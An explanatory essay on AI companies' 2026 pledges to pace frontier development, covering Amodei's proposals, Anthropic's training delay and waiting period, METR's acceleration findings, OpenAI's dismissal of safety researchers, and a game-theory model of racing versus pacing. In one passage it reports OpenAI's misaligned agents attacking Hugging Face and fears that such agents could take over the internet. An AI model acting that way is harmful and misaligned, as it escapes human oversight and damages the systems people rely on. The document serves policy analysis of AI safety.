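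The employees asked for the ability to slow down, but did not ask anyone to do so. They also did not say what the tools had to achieve or by when. Even so, the statement could change what companies expect of one another. John Schulman, now chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it helped to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. He also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves, before the government got involved.

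On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and called for slower progress in capabilities. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which made him worry that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of equally misaligned agents could take over the internet.

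Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. He had used similar reasoning to defend late regulation, and he now said the time for waiting was over.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees.
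2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

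His rivals responded within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, wrote, "Dario is right." OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details "need working through". In an interview released the same day, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

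Altman also called the evaluator proposal a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News. He welcomed federal safety standards, but said the company didn't have to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before addressing safety. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, the public would know that they really wanted regulations that favoured them, or were trying to influence the election.

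### What the pledges settle

Amodei's November essay answered part of that challenge. He announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model, and that it would briefly keep new models out of the research used to build their successors. He also outlined a federal law with five elements:

- risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside the company;
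- a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human guidance;
- pacing the frontier.

The table applies the four questions about promises to the main statements.

| Statement | Who must act | What counts as done | By when | What follows otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees, July | The US government, with other countries | Tools for pacing exist, with no test of whether they work | No date | Nothing stated |
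| Evaluator access, September | Anthropic, with OpenAI to follow | Outsiders have employee-like access | At once for Anthropic, no date for OpenAI | No penalty announced |
| Common standards and limits, September | Companies and democratic governments | An agreement, with the limits still to be set | No date | Nothing stated |
| Global agreement, September | Governments, including China's | Anything from a ban on dangerous uses to a speed limit | No date | Nothing stated |
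| Delayed training, November | Anthropic | Anthropic is satisfied with its safety and security progress | January 2027 | A longer delay |
| Waiting period, November | Anthropic | A new leading model does no capability research for 14 days after training | For each such model, as an experiment | No penalty announced |
| Federal law, November | Congress | A law with the five elements | No date | Current rules continue |

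Anthropic could do three of these things alone and has started on them. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei says a White House accord on superintelligence has since recommended similar steps for the whole industry. The commitments that would slow several companies at once depend on governments or rivals and have no dates.

The 14-day waiting period is the most precise of the pledges. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the pledge and calls the wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that Anthropic might need only six more generations of models after AI begins improving itself, in which case the waits would add up to 12 weeks.

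Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He argued that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately working on the next one, and said that Anthropic might lengthen its own two-week wait over time. But under the quoted wording, the company could still use its previous model for the same research during the wait. The wait may also delay Anthropic very little if it would have spent those two weeks testing the new model anyway.

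A conditional commitment could address the gap between 14 days and 60. Anthropic could promise to wait 60 days once OpenAI and Google accept the same rule, with embedded evaluators checking that all three comply. Until then, it would keep to its 14 days and lose nothing by making the offer.

Amodei's proposed law would apply to everyone, so companies would not need to trust their rivals. He wants it to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. He also wants companies that comply to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. That would give them a reason to do more than the law requires, whereas players in the threshold experiments mostly stopped at the required amount.

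### Why don't the companies slow down alone?

Amodei's first reason is competition from other American companies. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as writing that "a six-week delay is very substantial" when the companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival is three months behind and keeps working at the same pace, a six-week delay halves the lead.

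He also argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over authoritarian states, because beyond that Chinese projects would pull ahead and threaten national security. This limits how far American companies could slow down together, but it doesn't explain why they can't use up part of their shared lead.

Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and The Straits Times interprets the short waiting period as a sign of how hard it is to reconcile safety with investors' demand for new models. Competition law may also prevent rivals from agreeing to limit what they develop, though any of them could legally slow down alone.

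Finally, Amodei doesn't think stopping would be desirable even if it were possible. He believes AI will bring great benefits and that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but he doesn't say what evidence would persuade the company.

### What followed

METR, the non-profit evaluator, spent 11 weeks from mid-August to late October examining how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

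*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

METR collected its data within weeks of Amodei's essay, so most of the acceleration came before the essay, and the finding doesn't show that the September promises failed. It does show how much acceleration a slowdown would have to offset. If progress has doubled in speed, a company that cuts its pace by a quarter still advances one and a half times as fast as it did before the doubling.

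Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said it would wait longer if its progress on safety and security fell short. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. OpenAI had already paused some of its training in the summer, after the Hugging Face attack.

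OpenAI then had a dispute over the kind of outside scrutiny it had just endorsed. On 9 October it said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three rejected this account and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

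Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether the researchers mishandled information. A company may have to protect its secrets even from some of its own staff. But embedded evaluators depend partly on what employees are willing to tell them. Whoever was right in this case, evaluators may learn less if employees don't know which conversations could get them fired.

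Anthropic also limited what METR could publish. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR had the right to disclose the redactions.

### How fast is too fast?

A speed limit requires a way to measure speed. Lorica reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may differ.

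Suppose a law required developers to slow down once progress had doubled in speed. Anthropic could carry on if the speedup were estimated at a factor of 1.4, but it would have passed the limit some time ago if the estimate were 2.9.

Anthropic's own threshold, which also refers to a doubling, shows the difficulty. In early November the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, after reading METR's report, Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed it. The company announced four days later that it had.

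By 8 December, Anthropic and OpenAI were sharing data on how fast their models were improving, according to Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026). But they disagreed about how to measure the improvement and when to slow down. Sharing data is a step towards a joint commitment because it lets each company see more of what the other is doing. Without an agreed measure and limit, though, neither knows when it would have to act.

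### When would rivals slow down by themselves?

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would pace themselves without a government. Their model works as follows:

1. Each firm chooses a speed of development between zero and one at every moment. Its capability is the sum of its past progress, and the higher of the two firms' capabilities is the frontier.
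2. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g, slower than full speed.
3. While the frontier is at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time, and the risk may grow with the distance.
4. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

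Pausing doesn't immediately remove the danger, because existing models remain above the threshold until safety catches up. Once it has, both firms can advance safely at speed g.

The result depends on the risk of racing. If both firms slow down from full speed to g, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). If one slows down alone, it gives up (1 − g)α, which is more because its rival's progress keeps hurting it. These two amounts separate three regions:

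- If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is an equilibrium.
- If it is between the two amounts, the firms may either race or pace themselves, depending on what they expect of each other.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, only pacing survives, because a firm in the lead gains by holding back even against a rival that keeps racing.

Here is an example with invented numbers. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit by 20% a year and its rival's progress lowers it by 10%. Safety advances at half of full speed, and the firms discount future profits at 30% a year. Whenever the frontier is above the safety threshold, there is a constant yearly risk of disaster. The boundaries are then yearly risks of 5% and 10%. The table gives the value of each outcome in years of current profit, for firms that start level with each other and with the safety threshold.

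| Yearly risk of disaster | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibrium | Longest secrecy that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.3 | 4.0 | Racing | None |
| 6% | 3.8 | 4.0 | Either | 10 months |
| 9% | 3.4 | 4.0 | Either | 6 years |
| 12% | 3.1 | 4.0 | Pacing | Any length |

At a risk of 6% or 9%, both firms would rather slow down together, but neither wants to slow down if it expects the other to race. A joint commitment could move them from the equilibrium where both race to the one where both slow down. At 3%, racing is more profitable, so such an agreement would collapse unless a government added a penalty.

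The firms count only their own lost profits. People who could die in the disaster would presumably want the firms to slow down even if the risk were much lower than 5%.

Tan's players gain nothing by holding back, but Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch and respond to each other. They can maintain a slower pace by each threatening to race forever if the other speeds up.

Secrecy weakens this threat, as the last column shows. If a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a model, it can race until its rival notices and build a lasting lead. At a risk of 6%, pacing survives only if firms can hide their progress for no more than about 10 months. Fudenberg and Koh therefore argue that embedded evaluators could help by revealing internal progress sooner, which supports Amodei's first step. An evaluator would need to reveal only how capable the models are, so a company could keep many of its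 methods secret. But a published estimate of between 1.1 and 2.9 may be too vague to show whether a rival is keeping its word.

In the model, the threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, as if someone else did the safety work. In reality, developers do much of this research themselves, and each may hope that another will publish the results first. If neglect slowed safety work in the example from half of full speed to a quarter, the lower boundary would rise from 5% to 7.5%, and firms facing a 6% risk could no longer sustain pacing. More safety work would lower the boundary and make restraint easier.

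A slowdown therefore helps only as much as someone uses the extra time. Anthropic said it wanted its six-week delay partly to improve its next model's alignment, and that the delay let it move staff to security and monitoring. Those staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems. The fixes make Anthropic's models harder to steal or misuse, but other developers can't adopt them as they could a published method for aligning a system more capable than its overseers.
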